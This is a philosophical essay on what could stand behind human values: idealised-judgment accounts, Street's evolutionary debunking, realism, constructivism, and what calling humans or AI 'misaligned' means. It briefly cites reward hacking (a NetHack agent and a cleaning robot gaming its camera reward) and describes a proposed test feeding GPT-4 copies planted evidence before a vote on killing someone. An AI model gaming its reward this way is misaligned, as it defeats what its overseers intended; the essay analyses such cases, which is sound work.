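Idealised judgment has a better claim to authority than natural selection or a stranger's purpose. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* traces views of this kind to the intuition that the ends by which we evaluate someone's life must not be "completely alien" to that person's own. A smoker can easily dismiss the objection that his habit is spoiling his meat for the breeders. He will find it harder to dismiss the objection that he himself would want to stop if he understood what dying of lung disease is like, because it is based on things he cares about.

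Railton wanted an account of a person's good that would not be "intolerably alienating", and Sobel argues that informed desires satisfy this condition just as well as present ones do. If you would like butter pecan ice cream, it suits you, even if you have never thought of ordering it. Visitors to a town ask residents about the restaurants, and it would be odd to avoid asking for fear of forming alien desires.

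An ideal self may need to know more than a few facts about restaurants, however. In a 1995 paper, the philosopher Connie Rosati made two objections to accounts that require full information, and Norlin (1995) sets them out in a review. One is that the adviser may care about things the person doesn't. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends about their faults. To know everything about her options, her adviser has to know how uncomfortable this makes the friends, and knowing that fully requires empathy. The adviser therefore wants her to be more tactful. But if the woman has no empathy herself, she may not care what the adviser wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order chocolate pie.

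Rosati also doubts that a single adviser could compare very different lives. Eating liquorice ice cream rather than peach barely changes a person's tastes. But a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" require different sorts of character. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no settled personality from which to prefer either. Sobel had raised a related problem. Nobody could know from experience what all of their possible first kisses would be like, because only one could be first.

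Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Rosati's objections also apply only to advisers who know everything. An adviser who knew as much as the person is capable of knowing would stay much closer to the person, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept an account of that kind.

Rosati also objected that full information accounts identify people with their current motivations, although a person's ideal of who to be can conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are part of a person's motivations. If the tactless woman sometimes wishes she were kinder, the adviser with empathy speaks for part of her. If she has no such wish, and wouldn't form one even if someone patiently explained her friends' feelings to her, it is hard to see why she should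 listen to that adviser.

This suggests that an ideal self's authority is a matter of degree, and Yudkowsky's plan treats it that way. He calls an extrapolated wish short-distance if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it, medium-distance if agreement would take a long education, and long-distance if the person would find it incomprehensible. A distant self's wishes should more easily stop us from doing something than direct what we do. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, though it probably would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

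Carlsmith describes an even more distant adviser, a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It recommends a universe of light bouncing among tiny mirrors, which is "kind of like happiness" but apparently not conscious, and it warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. The adviser may be right, but the present Carlsmith can see the appeal of the puppies and not of the mirrors, and knowing that the adviser developed out of his own mind doesn't reassure him much. An ideal self further from the present one might reveal more mistakes, but the person has less reason to take its word for them.

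### Repairing the watch

Idealised judgment seems to pass the test of independence easily, since it can differ from what a person now wants, as it does for the woman who wants to marry her sweetheart. But it is less clear what justifies the difference. David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) makes this objection with an example about a watch.

If things are good for us only because we would want them under certain conditions, we need a reason to choose those conditions over others. The natural answer is that ignorance and anger distort our judgment, but this seems to assume that there is already a right answer for our judgment to miss, which subjectivists deny. For comparison, we have reason to keep a watch's battery charged because a watch with a weak battery may show the wrong time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be wrong, and we would lose that reason for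 charging it.

Enoch thinks this leaves them with a dilemma. If what is good for people depends on what they want, the obvious choice is to use their actual desires, but then it would be good for the woman to marry her sweetheart. Informed desires give more plausible answers. But if we choose them for that reason, we are choosing a procedure because it gives the answers we already believed, and many other procedures could do the same.

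Lewis pointed out that when people are unsure whether something would be good, they try to imagine it more fully, as the theory would lead us to expect. Enoch replies that they do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that there is a truth about value to discover. He allows defenders of the theory one way to avoid this objection, which is to present it openly as a revision of what people now mean by "good". Sobel observes that several of the best-known defenders have done this.

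Sobel's own answer begins with an example about ice cream. To find out which flavour someone likes best, an expert might have the taster rinse her mouth between samples, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case toothpaste spoils the first. The expert can do this without any idea which flavour she will prefer. The precautions help to get the facts right about what each flavour is like to eat, but they don't require a further fact about which flavour deserves to be her favourite.

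Sobel thinks informing someone's desires works the same way. The woman wants a happy marriage to her sweetheart, but no such marriage is available. In a sense, she wants the marriage she falsely imagines, not the one she would get. If we start from the idea that what we want determines what is good for us, we already have a reason to ask whether we really want the thing itself. Sobel adds that anyone rigging the procedure to get particular answers would be unlikely to choose one whose results are so hard to know.

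This is a good reason to correct a person's information, although the ice cream example makes the correction look easier to justify than it is. The taster presumably already wanted a flavour she would enjoy, so tasting may only show her the means to that end, as in Fred's diamond example. Sobel anticipates this objection and replies that Enoch can't rely on it, because Enoch would also demand a reason for giving special weight to the ends a person already has.

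The reply also doesn't justify other common corrections, such as Firth's requirement that the observer be dispassionate or Yudkowsky's that we be more like the people we wish we were. An angry man may know exactly what revenge would be like and want it anyway. He already wants revenge as it really is, and he may stop wanting it when he calms down without having learned anything. Carlsmith asks why we should trust people when they are calm rather than when they are worked up, if there is no independent truth for strong feeling to obscure. The man himself might prefer to decide when calm, but that preference is one more desire alongside his desire for revenge.

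Enoch did not accept Sobel's answer, and in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* he repeated that these theories rarely let all of our actual responses count. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both sides have overlooked the different roles idealisation can play, and that subjectivism does require us to idealise our attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. The dispute continues, but it seems to matter more for some corrections than for others. A person who has misunderstood an option has a clear reason to want better information about it. It is much less clear why becoming calmer, kinder or more consistent should count as a correction, unless the person already cares about these qualities or they help people to see something that is good anyway.

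### More than one ideal self

Even if every correction had a good reason behind it, the corrections might not lead to a single result. A person can encounter the same books, people and experiences in different orders and end up with different values. Carlsmith imagines someone who meets a woman at a party who likes the Stoics and cryptocurrency, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and falls in with libertarians. If they had gone to a different party, they might have adopted a different philosophy. Full information might remove such differences, but nobody has shown that it would.

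Another of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that turns most of its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If her ideal self has read everything, it has read the novel and is an egoist. She would call this brainwashing before reading the novel and seeing the truth afterwards. If engineers had designed her, we could ask them whether they had meant her to be an altruist or an egoist. Without a designer or an independent truth about values, we need some other way to decide whether reading the novel improves her judgment or damages it.

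Carlsmith considers whether the right way to correct the altruist's judgment is the way she now favours, which might mean leaving the book unread. But she may be as undecided about methods as she is about values. Her present opinions about method could also be mistaken, and this approach would put them beyond criticism. Some people would choose a method that locked in their existing beliefs and kept them from learning anything awkward.

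We could ask instead which method she would favour after her judgment had improved, but the answer depends on how it improves. Someone whom the novel turns into an egoist may be delighted to have read it, and a skilled brainwasher can produce victims who are grateful for the brainwashing, so an ideal self's approval of its own history proves very little. Simply adding more thinking doesn't help either. If ten copies of a person thought about a question for a thousand years, we could still ask why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. We have to stop somewhere, and no further process will have checked the point where we stop.

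Carlsmith allows that the methods might converge. Even if they don't, they might agree about a good deal. A standard can be useful even if it is vague. For example, some men are plainly bald, although nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald.

### Ten choices

Suppose Ruth has just retired at sixty and has ten choices to make. We correct her judgment in four ways that all seem reasonable, producing four versions of Ruth. Each knows what every option would be like for her and for everyone else it affects. The first has only this knowledge. The second also reflects quietly for a year, until no strong feeling is affecting her. The third spends the year talking to her family, her friends and people who have tried each option. The fourth has the courage and generosity that Ruth wishes she had.

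| Choice | Ruth now | Facts only | Quiet year | Year of talk | Wished-for traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruin a colleague who took credit for her work | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Buy a bigger house than her sister's | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Join the yacht club | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Learn the cello | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Get to know her shy grandson | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
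| Spend a week alone each spring | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep up an old friendship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Go on reading to a blind neighbour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leave her savings to strangers in need, not her family | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spend her summers acting with a touring theatre | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The four versions agree on eight of the ten choices. On the first six, they all disagree with Ruth as she is now. For example, the colleague has three children to support, and once Ruth can picture their kitchen, she no longer wants revenge, even while she is angry. We can say that Ruth is mistaken about these six by the standard of her own better judgment, without deciding which version is the real standard. Each version is also close enough to Ruth to explain its reasons to her, so she has some reason to listen. All four versions keep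 her friendship and her reading to the neighbour, so she has no reason by this standard to give them up.

The last two choices are different. In the quiet year, the pull of Ruth's family weakens and she thinks more about who needs the money most, while a year of talking to her family strengthens that pull. If she leaves her savings to her family, two of her better-informed selves will approve and two won't, so it would be wrong to tell her either that she has failed to match her idealised judgment or that it supports her. But the choice still matters, and she needn't make it at random. Carlsmith thinks that choices like this are partly a matter of deciding who to be, and that a person can treat ideal selves as advisers without having to obey them. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI should leave options open where humanity's extrapolated wishes diverge. Ruth could do the same by trying the theatre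 for one summer and making a will that she can change.

The agreement among the four versions of Ruth is not due to chance. If each version had tossed a coin for each choice, we would expect all four to agree on only one or two of the ten. But the versions aren't independent, since they all started as Ruth and learned the same facts, so their agreement doesn't establish that whatever they all endorse is the standard for her values.

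Unanimity is enough to identify some of Ruth's present values as mistakes, but it is too incomplete to be the whole standard, since it doesn't settle what to do about the savings or the theatre. It may not even settle how to act where all four versions agree. If Ruth can have either the cello or the weeks alone but not both, the four versions may rank them differently.

The list of agreed choices also depends on which versions of Ruth we admit. Suppose we add a fifth, who has spent ten years in a monastery and no longer cares about cellos or grandsons. The versions now agree on six choices instead of eight, and adding more versions could lower that number but never raise it. It seems better to exclude the fifth Ruth because she is too different from Ruth to speak for her than because losing interest in her grandson must be a mistake. The second reason uses a judgment about what is valuable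 to choose the standard of value. But difference is a matter of degree, and reasonable people will draw the line in different places, so some of the eight verdicts are more secure than others. We don't know how many secure verdicts a real person has, because nobody can carry out the four corrections.

Unanimity can also protect values much worse than Ruth's. Suppose a torturer knows exactly what his victims feel and enjoys his work more because of it. He is calm and consistent, and has no wish to be kinder. Every reasonable correction of his judgment might leave his cruelty in place, and by this standard he would then be making no mistake. His victims could truthfully say that they object and that their better-informed selves would too. But if they mean that he is wrong whatever anyone would think on reflection, they are appealing to a standard beyond anyone's judgment.

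## Do independent moral facts stand behind human values, or does nothing?

*Moral realism* is the view that there are *independent moral facts*, truths about what is good or right that hold whatever anyone thinks or wants. If moral realism is true, people's values can be wrong even though nobody designed people, just as a child can get seven times eight wrong even though nobody decided that the answer is fifty-six. A torturer could then be mistaken even if his cruelty survives every reasonable correction of his own judgment. Another view is that nothing stands behind human values.

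### A standard that nobody made

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) defines realism as the claim that at least some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, which include desires, feelings of approval and considered judgments. A person's attitudes can still affect what is true of that person. If Hitler had valued peace and human rights, he would not have been depraved. But given what he did value, a realist thinks he was depraved regardless of what anyone, including Hitler, thinks about it or would think on reflection.

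Realists don't have to take this view of everything. Enoch points out in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism* that realism is only the view that some moral truths are objective. A realist can accept that a woman's tastes determine whether she should learn the cello and still deny that they affect whether she may poison her neighbour.

Realists also disagree about what the facts are like. Naturalists think goodness is a natural property, in the way that water is H₂O. Non-naturalists think facts about value are a separate kind of fact and don't cause anything. Street counts naturalists as realists only if they think the good would have stayed the same had our attitudes been different. On Railton's theory, if a long life is good for Ann, that is only because she would want one if she were fully informed, so a change in what she would want would change what is good for her. A realist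 in Street's sense thinks a long life could be good for Ann even if no amount of information would make her want it.

Independent moral facts pass the test of independence by definition. They could also have definite content. For instance, long before anyone thought of choosing a child's genes for musical talent, there could have been a fact about whether parents may do so. But defining a standard that passes these tests is easier than showing that it exists, that we have any idea what it requires, and that it gives anyone a reason to change.

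### Trained on the wrong signal

Street first claims that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. People almost everywhere think that their children's survival matters, that they should repay kindness, and that someone who deliberately harms them deserves punishment. Hardly anyone thinks that being related to someone is a reason to harm them, or that altruists deserve punishment. The common judgments are the ones that would have helped our ancestors leave descendants. Chimpanzees seem to have something similar, since they tend to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

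Street thinks our ancestors inherited simple tendencies, like a bird's urge to feed its chicks, rather than moral principles. These tendencies influenced the judgments that people later put into words. If we had evolved more like the social insects, we would probably care much less about our own survival and much more about the colony's. Street admits that the details are speculative, but the argument depends only on this broad picture.

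A realist has to explain how natural selection's influence on our values relates to the independent moral facts. One possible answer is that the two are unrelated. Street compares this to letting the wind and tides steer a boat bound for Bermuda, which would get there only by luck. If we answered twenty basic moral questions at random, with two possible answers each, our chance of getting fifteen or more right would be about 2%.

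A realist might reply that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street agrees that reflection has changed people's values a great deal, but argues that we can examine a value only by relying on other values. If selection distorted nearly all of them, we would be checking distorted values against other distorted values.

The realist can instead say that selection favoured people who could recognise the moral facts. Derek Parfit suggested that selection may have favoured our ancestors' ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured long necks in giraffes. Street treats this *tracking account* as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival, the *adaptive link account*. On the rival account, judgments about value worked much like the reflex that pulls a hand back from a hot stove. They spread because they led people to act in ways that left more descendants, whether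 or not the judgments were true.

Street thinks the adaptive link account is simpler than the tracking account because it doesn't need independent moral facts. She also thinks it is clearer. Noticing a predator helps an animal survive, but it is hard to see how noticing a non-natural moral fact would, and an animal that could detect facts irrelevant to its survival would be wasting energy. Finally, she thinks the adaptive link account explains more. People tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, which probably helped our ancestors because insiders were more likely to be relatives or to return favours. A defender of the tracking account can hardly explain this tendency by saying that outsiders really do deserve worse treatment.

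Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account fail. Naturalists seem best placed to use this account. If goodness were, say, whatever helps groups cooperate, noticing it could have been useful. But Street would then ask how we know that goodness is this natural property and not some other, since selection influenced that judgment too.

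If there are independent moral facts and Street is right about selection, then natural selection trained humans on the wrong signal. It favored values that led to more descendants, whether or not those values were morally correct. The cleaning robot has a similar problem when it is rewarded for a low camera reading instead of a tidy room. But the robot's owner can look at the room directly. We can check our values only against other values from the same training, as if the owner could see the room only through the camera.

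### Can realists explain the match?

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, agrees that realists need to explain why our beliefs about value match the independent truths. He suggests that neither causes the other and that something else explains the match, just as two clocks may agree because the same person set both. In his explanation, the link is that survival is generally good. Selection pushed our ancestors towards valuing what helped them survive, and so towards values that are roughly right. The match needn't be close, because realists accept that people make many moral mistakes.

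Philosophers call this a *third-factor* explanation. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout from a Harvard course, credits Robert Nozick with the first one and says that a single fact must make a judgment both useful and true. For example, fires injure children. This fact made it useful for our ancestors to believe they should keep children away from fires, because injured children often died. It also makes the belief true, because injuries are bad for children.

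Street asks how we know that injuries are bad for children, or that survival is good. Natural selection would have led us to think so whether or not it was true. She compares two ways of defending our eyesight. One is to say that we see six chairs, and there are in fact six chairs, so our eyes must be working. A better one is to say that animals that couldn't detect large objects tended to walk into them or get eaten by them. Both defences rely on eyesight at some point, but Street thinks the first gives us no reason at all to trust it. She thinks third-factor explanations fail to support our moral beliefs in the same way.

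Parfit replied that Street is asking for something impossible. We couldn't show that a clock is right without assuming anything about what time it is, but that wouldn't show that the clock was wrong. The handout adds that the story about animals and large objects doesn't support our eyesight any better than the chairs do. Suppose we find a book of unknown origin about a forgotten period of history, and we read in it that experts destroyed every unreliable book of this kind. That would give us no reason to trust the book.

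Realists can also dispute the 2% figure, which depends on the assumption that each of our answers is as likely to be wrong as right. Someone who thinks agony is far more likely to be bad than good has no obvious reason to accept that assumption.

These replies show that realism is compatible with evolution and that our values could be roughly right, but they don't help us tell whether our values are right. Charles Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A philosopher among such people could also give a third-factor explanation, saying that the good of the hive is what matters and that selection had luckily led her people to value it. She would find this as convincing as we find Enoch's version, and at most one of us would be right.

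Pain may be the realist's best example, because it is hard to believe that agony is bad only in our opinion. Street replies that what makes a sensation painful is partly that we dislike it. After some drugs or operations, patients report that they have the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them. If a new drug made a patient enjoy the feeling of a broken leg, it would be odd to say that the feeling itself gave him a reason to stop it. So the badness of pain seems to depend on an attitude. But a realist can accept that pain involves dislike and still think that it is bad whatever anyone *judges* about it. For example, a torturer's belief that his victims' agony is good doesn't change the fact that they dislike it.

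### What this implies for aligning AI

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider what arguments like Street's imply for choosing an AI system's values. They distinguish the goal engineers specify, the goal they intend, and the correct goal. In the NetHack case, the specified goal differed from the intended one. Dale and Saad are also concerned with cases where the intended goal differs from the correct one, so that an AI system could do exactly what its engineers meant and still do wrong.

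If the arguments succeed, they show that our values are unjustified, but not that they are false. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You might still be right, but you would no longer have good grounds for thinking so. If evolution has undermined the justification for all our values in the same way, engineers can't avoid the problem by telling an AI system to follow whichever moral theory is true, because their judgment that it should do so would be one of the values in doubt.

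Dale and Saad think that arguments against particular values are more plausible. For example, natural selection may have given us a bias towards our own group, which could lead us to dismiss the interests of digital minds for no good reason. But a system that learned to discard such biases might go too far and stop valuing friends and family. If a system first came across these arguments after its release, its values could change unexpectedly. Dale and Saad think it is safer for a system to change its values too little than too much, because people can correct it later.

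Dale and Saad suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only if most or all of its members agree. In one proposed test, three copies of the language model GPT-4 would play a utilitarian, a believer in moral rules and a defender of common sense. They would read made-up evidence that the human belief that early death is bad came from evolution and has no basis in moral fact. They would then vote on whether to kill a person for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person doesn't exist. If the vote had to be unanimous, one refusal would block the killing. Dale and Saad admit that this approach is unsuitable where delay is dangerous, as in driving on a highway. It also can't show which values are correct. All three copies learned from human writing, so if evolution misled everyone about something, they may well all make the same mistake.

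### Would moral facts give anyone a reason?

Even if we knew the moral facts, we could ask why they should matter to us. One realist answer is that we need them to make decisions. When a woman wonders whether to leave her husband, she seems to be looking for the right answer, not just picking one. As Worsnip explains, Enoch argues that we are justified in believing in truths about what we ought to do because they are indispensable for deliberation, much as we are justified in believing in some of the things scientists believe in because they are indispensable for explanation. But if electrons explain what we observe, that is evidence that they exist, while it is less clear why our needing moral truths would be evidence that there are any.

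Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, grants that there are independent moral truths and that we know many of them, but denies that this settles what to do. Suppose that in some emergency we ought to kill one person to save five, and that another community has a similar word, "twin-ought", for a different property. In the same emergency, we twin-ought to let the five die. Both claims are true. A traveller who has learned both words could know everything about both properties and still have to decide what to do. Telling her that she ought to do what she ought to do wouldn't help, because she also twin-ought to do what she twin-ought to do.

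Realists might say that "ought" marks a more fundamental division in nature than "twin-ought" does. Clarke-Doane borrows a reply from the philosopher Matti Eklund. If one community's word "tasty" happened to apply to all the foods containing a certain chemical element, its word would mark a more fundamental division than ours, but its people wouldn't therefore have better taste. Realists might also say that concluding that one ought to do something is the same as deciding to do it. Clarke-Doane answers that a commitment, not a fact, would then settle the matter.

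This seems to show that no fact can make a decision for us, but neither can any other standard. Ruth could know what all her ideal selves would choose and still wonder whether to choose it. The test of authority requires only that failing to match the standard gives a person a reason to change. Realism passes that test if one of the independent facts is that the torturer has a reason to stop. Critics will doubt that this is much of a reason if nothing the torturer cares about could ever lead him to act on it.

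### Sartre's paper-knife

Jean-Paul Sartre thought that people have no standard until they choose one. His 1945 lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism* uses the example of a paper-knife, whose maker knows what it is and what it is for before making it. If God had made people, each of us would likewise carry out an idea that God already had. Sartre was an atheist and concluded that a person exists first and acquires a purpose only by choosing and acting.

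Sartre described a student who came to him during the German occupation of France. The Germans had killed the student's brother, and he wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French forces in England. But his mother lived only for him and would have despaired if he left. Sartre thought no moral system could settle this, and told him he was free and had to choose.

The paper-knife illustrates well what people lack if nobody made them, but it doesn't show that they lack a standard. Nobody made the number seven for a purpose, and there are still facts about what it is divisible by. Sartre's conclusion follows only if a standard for our values must come from a maker, which a realist denies. The student's difficulty doesn't settle the matter either, because a realist can say that his two options were about equally good, or that one was better and he couldn't tell which.

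### Mackie's error theory

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie argued against independent moral facts in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He thought that when people call something wrong, they mean it is wrong regardless of what anyone wants, but that nothing is wrong in this way. On this view, called an *error theory*, ordinary claims that something is morally wrong are meaningful but false, just as seventeenth-century accusations of witchcraft were false because there were no witches.

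One of his arguments is that differences between moral codes are easier to explain by how people live than by how well they perceive moral facts. For example, people seem to approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. Another is the "argument from queerness", which Harms, in *Evolution of Normative Systems*, says has had a lasting influence on contemporary ethics. According to this argument, a moral fact would be very unlike anything else in the universe, because knowing it would both tell people what to do and motivate them to do it. We would also need some special ability to detect it.

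Realists often reply that other facts we accept are strange too. Numbers don't cause anything, yet we seem to know a good deal about them. Facts about what the evidence supports may resemble moral facts even more, since they concern what people ought to believe. Without such facts, nobody could have a good reason to believe Mackie's theory. Mackie could answer that we can understand evidence without such strange facts, but it is not easy to reject every "ought" in ethics and keep the ones needed for argument.

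If Mackie is right, people talk about their values as if they were looking at the table for the cleaning robot, with one column for the score and another for what the owner wanted, when there is only one column. Mackie still thought people need moral rules to live together, but they have to invent them, as the title of his book suggests.

### Reasons from a person's own point of view

Street agrees with Mackie that no values are independent of us, but denies that all claims about value are false. She favours *constructivism*, in which truths about a person's reasons depend on that person's values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, the view is appealing because it promises truths that don't depend on what we actually judge but still have authority for us. In Street's version, a man who thinks he has a reason to treat outsiders badly is mistaken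 if that judgment wouldn't survive a thorough comparison with his other values. Like the similar view that idealised judgment is the standard, this has the advantage that the man already cares about the values that count against him.

Constructivism also avoids the coincidence that troubles realists, because it posits no independent moral facts for selection to have led us away from. We think it is bad to break our bones, and selection would have led us to think so. For Street, this is no coincidence, since breaking our bones is bad because we are creatures who think so and would go on thinking so after reflection.

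Learning about evolution could still change what we ought to value. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but who would give it up if he knew all the facts, including how the belief evolved. In that case he is mistaken by his own standard.

The hard case for constructivism is an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose highest aim is to make other people suffer. He is *ideally coherent*, meaning he has no false beliefs and no values that conflict with this aim. Constructivism seems to imply that he has good reason to torture people for fun. Street accepts this and argues that it is less shocking than it sounds. The rest of us would still have excellent reasons to stop him. She also doubts that realists do any better, since they must explain why they are more likely to be right than Caligula, or than an equally coherent person who cares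 only about counting blades of grass.

Christine Korsgaard, a constructivist who follows Immanuel Kant, thinks that Caligula is making a mistake. In her view, anyone who acts for reasons has to value the ability to do so, and therefore has to value it in other people. If she is right, the same standard applies to everyone simply because they have values. Critics doubt that Caligula would be inconsistent if he valued this ability in himself but not in his victims, since a man can value his own career without valuing his rival's.

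The Harvard handout challenges Street's view that anyone who examined their own values carefully enough would arrive at constructivism. Some people may be more certain that even a coherent Caligula has no reason to torture than they are of any philosophical premise, and they would reject constructivism if they compared it with their other values. The handout argues that Street, like the realist, has to rely on judgments about value that evolution may have influenced. So Street has shown how people could have reasons without independent moral facts, but she has not ruled those facts out.

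### Words that outlive a lawgiver

In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that the moral sense of "ought" is left over from centuries of Christian belief in God as a lawgiver. We can say that an engine ought to have oil, and mean only that it will run badly without it. But people who say that someone *morally* ought to tell the truth seem to be reporting a verdict, as if some law required it. Anscombe thought that many people kept using the word this way after they gave up the belief in a lawgiver. She compared this to keeping the word "criminal" after criminal law had been abolished and forgotten.

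Anscombe, a Catholic, did believe in a divine lawgiver, but she advised philosophers who didn't to stop using "morally wrong" and say instead that an action was, for example, unjust or untruthful. Realists can reply that where a word came from doesn't settle what it means now. Perhaps people once thought of wrongness as breaking God's law and later found that cruelty would be wrong even without such a law. But Anscombe's argument is a useful warning that a word can keep its force after people have given up the belief that made sense of it.

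"Misaligned" may be another such word when people apply it to human beings. A mechanic who calls a car's wheels misaligned is comparing them with the manufacturer's specifications, and a researcher who calls an AI system misaligned is usually comparing it with what its designers wanted. Someone who calls humans misaligned with evolution is no longer referring to a designer, but may still imply that something has gone wrong and needs repair. As TekhneMakre came to see, natural selection has no preferences about the future for people to defy.

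Borrowed words of this kind can be harmless. Biologists call some mutations "copying errors", although no one intended cells to copy their DNA exactly. The phrase misleads hardly anyone, because biologists can say exactly how the copy differs from the original, and they don't conclude that every mutation is bad. Humans would not exist without such errors. "Misaligned" is equally harmless if it means only that people pursue something other than what selection favoured. It becomes a leftover in Anscombe's sense when someone treats that difference as a reason for people to change, but can't say whose intention or what other standard provides the reason.

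### Which mistakes are left?

If nothing stands behind human values, people can still be mistaken in many ways.

| Mistake | Example | Still possible? |
|---|---|---|
| False belief about means | A father gives his baby honey for a cough, not knowing that it can cause botulism | Yes |
| Ignorance of what something is like | A couple long to live by the sea and then find that they hate the wind | Yes |
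| Conflict among values | A manager believes that everyone deserves a hearing but never lets junior staff speak | Yes |
| Caring above all about the wrong thing | Caligula wants other people to suffer | No |
| Failing to care about something that matters | Nobody would ever mind the suffering of fish, however much they learned | No |
| A whole species with the wrong values | People who live like hive bees think it a duty to kill their brothers | No |

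The father's mistake is the simplest, because honey is dangerous to babies whatever anyone values. The manager has gone wrong because he breaks a principle he accepts. Wanting two things that compete, such as a career and long holidays, is not in itself a mistake. The manager could resolve the conflict with his principle by listening to junior staff or by giving the principle up. If nothing stands behind his values, he has only his other values to help him decide which to do.

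The last three mistakes are impossible only if the people concerned have no false beliefs or conflicting values that would explain them. Few of history's worst values would have met that condition. Many defenders of American slavery believed falsehoods about the people they enslaved, and many of them also said that all men are created equal, so they were mistaken even if there are no moral facts. But if there are no moral facts, abolitionists could not truthfully have called a slaveholder's values mistaken if he understood exactly what he was doing to people and had never claimed that they were his equals. They would still have had just as much reason to free the people he held, because they cared about those people.

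## When does it make sense to call humans misaligned?

Alignment is a relation, so "humans are misaligned" is incomplete, like "Anna is taller", unless we say what they are misaligned with. A slaveholder who understood what he was doing may have made no mistake by his own standards, but his values clashed with those of the people he enslaved. He was misaligned with them whether or not there are any moral facts.

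### Aligned with whom?

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI system is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He called this *intent alignment* in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. A typical failure would be a system that wants a lot of paperclips when humanity wants to flourish.

The definition concerns what the system is trying to do, not how well it succeeds. An assistant who buys her employer apples because she wrongly thinks he prefers them to oranges is still aligned with him. The employer also doesn't have to want the right things. In 2019 a typical American household spent about 3% of its budget on gifts and charity. An AI system that helped the household spend its money as the household wished would be aligned with it, and anyone who thought the household should give away half its money would have a complaint about the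 household rather than the system.

We can apply the same definition to people. If there is a God, a monk who spends his life trying to do what God wants is aligned with God, even if he is mistaken about what God wants. But nobody can be aligned or misaligned with natural selection in this sense, because it doesn't want anything. Moral facts don't want anything either, though a person can still try to do what is right.

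Someone can also try to do what another person wants without sharing that person's values. A plumber fixes a stranger's tap for the money, and a believer may obey God only out of fear of hell. Both are aligned by Christiano's definition, but if human values are supposed to match God's purposes, the believer's values don't. Calling human values misaligned therefore requires a different sense of the word, in which values are misaligned with a standard if they don't match it.

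*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that we can't judge whether a system is aligned without saying for whom, to what degree and by what standard. LaCroix uses the principal-agent model to identify three sources of misalignment: the agent may have the wrong objective, the principal and the agent may have different information, and there may be several principals who want different things. Solving one doesn't guarantee solving the others. The assistant who buys apples has the right motive but lacks information, which LaCroix would count as a source of misalignment. A nurse may do exactly what her patients want and still be at odds with the hospital's accountants, so there is no point in asking whether she is simply "aligned".

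Humans may also be misaligned with one another. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith considers the fear that a very powerful AI whose values differed slightly from ours would turn the universe into something we found worthless. If small differences matter that much, he asks, aren't people "paperclippers" relative to each other? A utilitarian who wants as much bliss as possible and one who wants only to prevent suffering agree about most things today, but with unlimited power the first might fill the universe with joy and the second might empty it. Perhaps they would agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended this hypothesis. He still expects a great many people would create something much better than paperclips. He also thinks we should be wary of judging people by what they would do as dictators of the universe, since they have always lived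 together partly by limiting one another's power. This kind of misalignment is symmetrical. If Bob wants everything for Bob and Sally wants everything for Sally, each is misaligned with the other, but this doesn't show that either has the wrong values.

### Does an intention need something behind it?

The NetHack team wanted their agent to find the Oracle, so eating yellow mold was a hack. Presumably they wanted it to find the Oracle because they were testing a way of training agents. They were presumably doing that to improve AI, which they may have wanted for the sake of medicine, money or curiosity. For each aim, we can ask what makes it the right one to have. Perhaps these questions go on forever, perhaps they stop at an aim that no other aim justifies, or perhaps people check their aims against one another and none is more basic than the rest.

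Aristotle rejected an endless series of purposes at the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics* because he thought our desires would be empty if we chose everything for the sake of something else. Real people also run out of reasons quite quickly, and the NetHack researchers probably would too. This is a problem even if an endless series only requires a person to be able to give a further reason whenever someone asks.

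If the questions stop, the last aim can still correct other things, even if it seems arbitrary. Standards often work this way. From 1889 to 1960, the metre was defined as the distance between two marks on a metal bar near Paris. A carpenter's ruler could be too short because it didn't match the bar, although there was nothing for the bar itself to match. Similarly, the cleaning robot's owner may want a tidy room for no further reason, and a robot that covers the camera has still failed to give him one. If his intention could correct the reward only when something stood behind it, we would have to settle the foundations of ethics before calling anything a hack, whereas the NetHack team only needed to see what their agent was doing.

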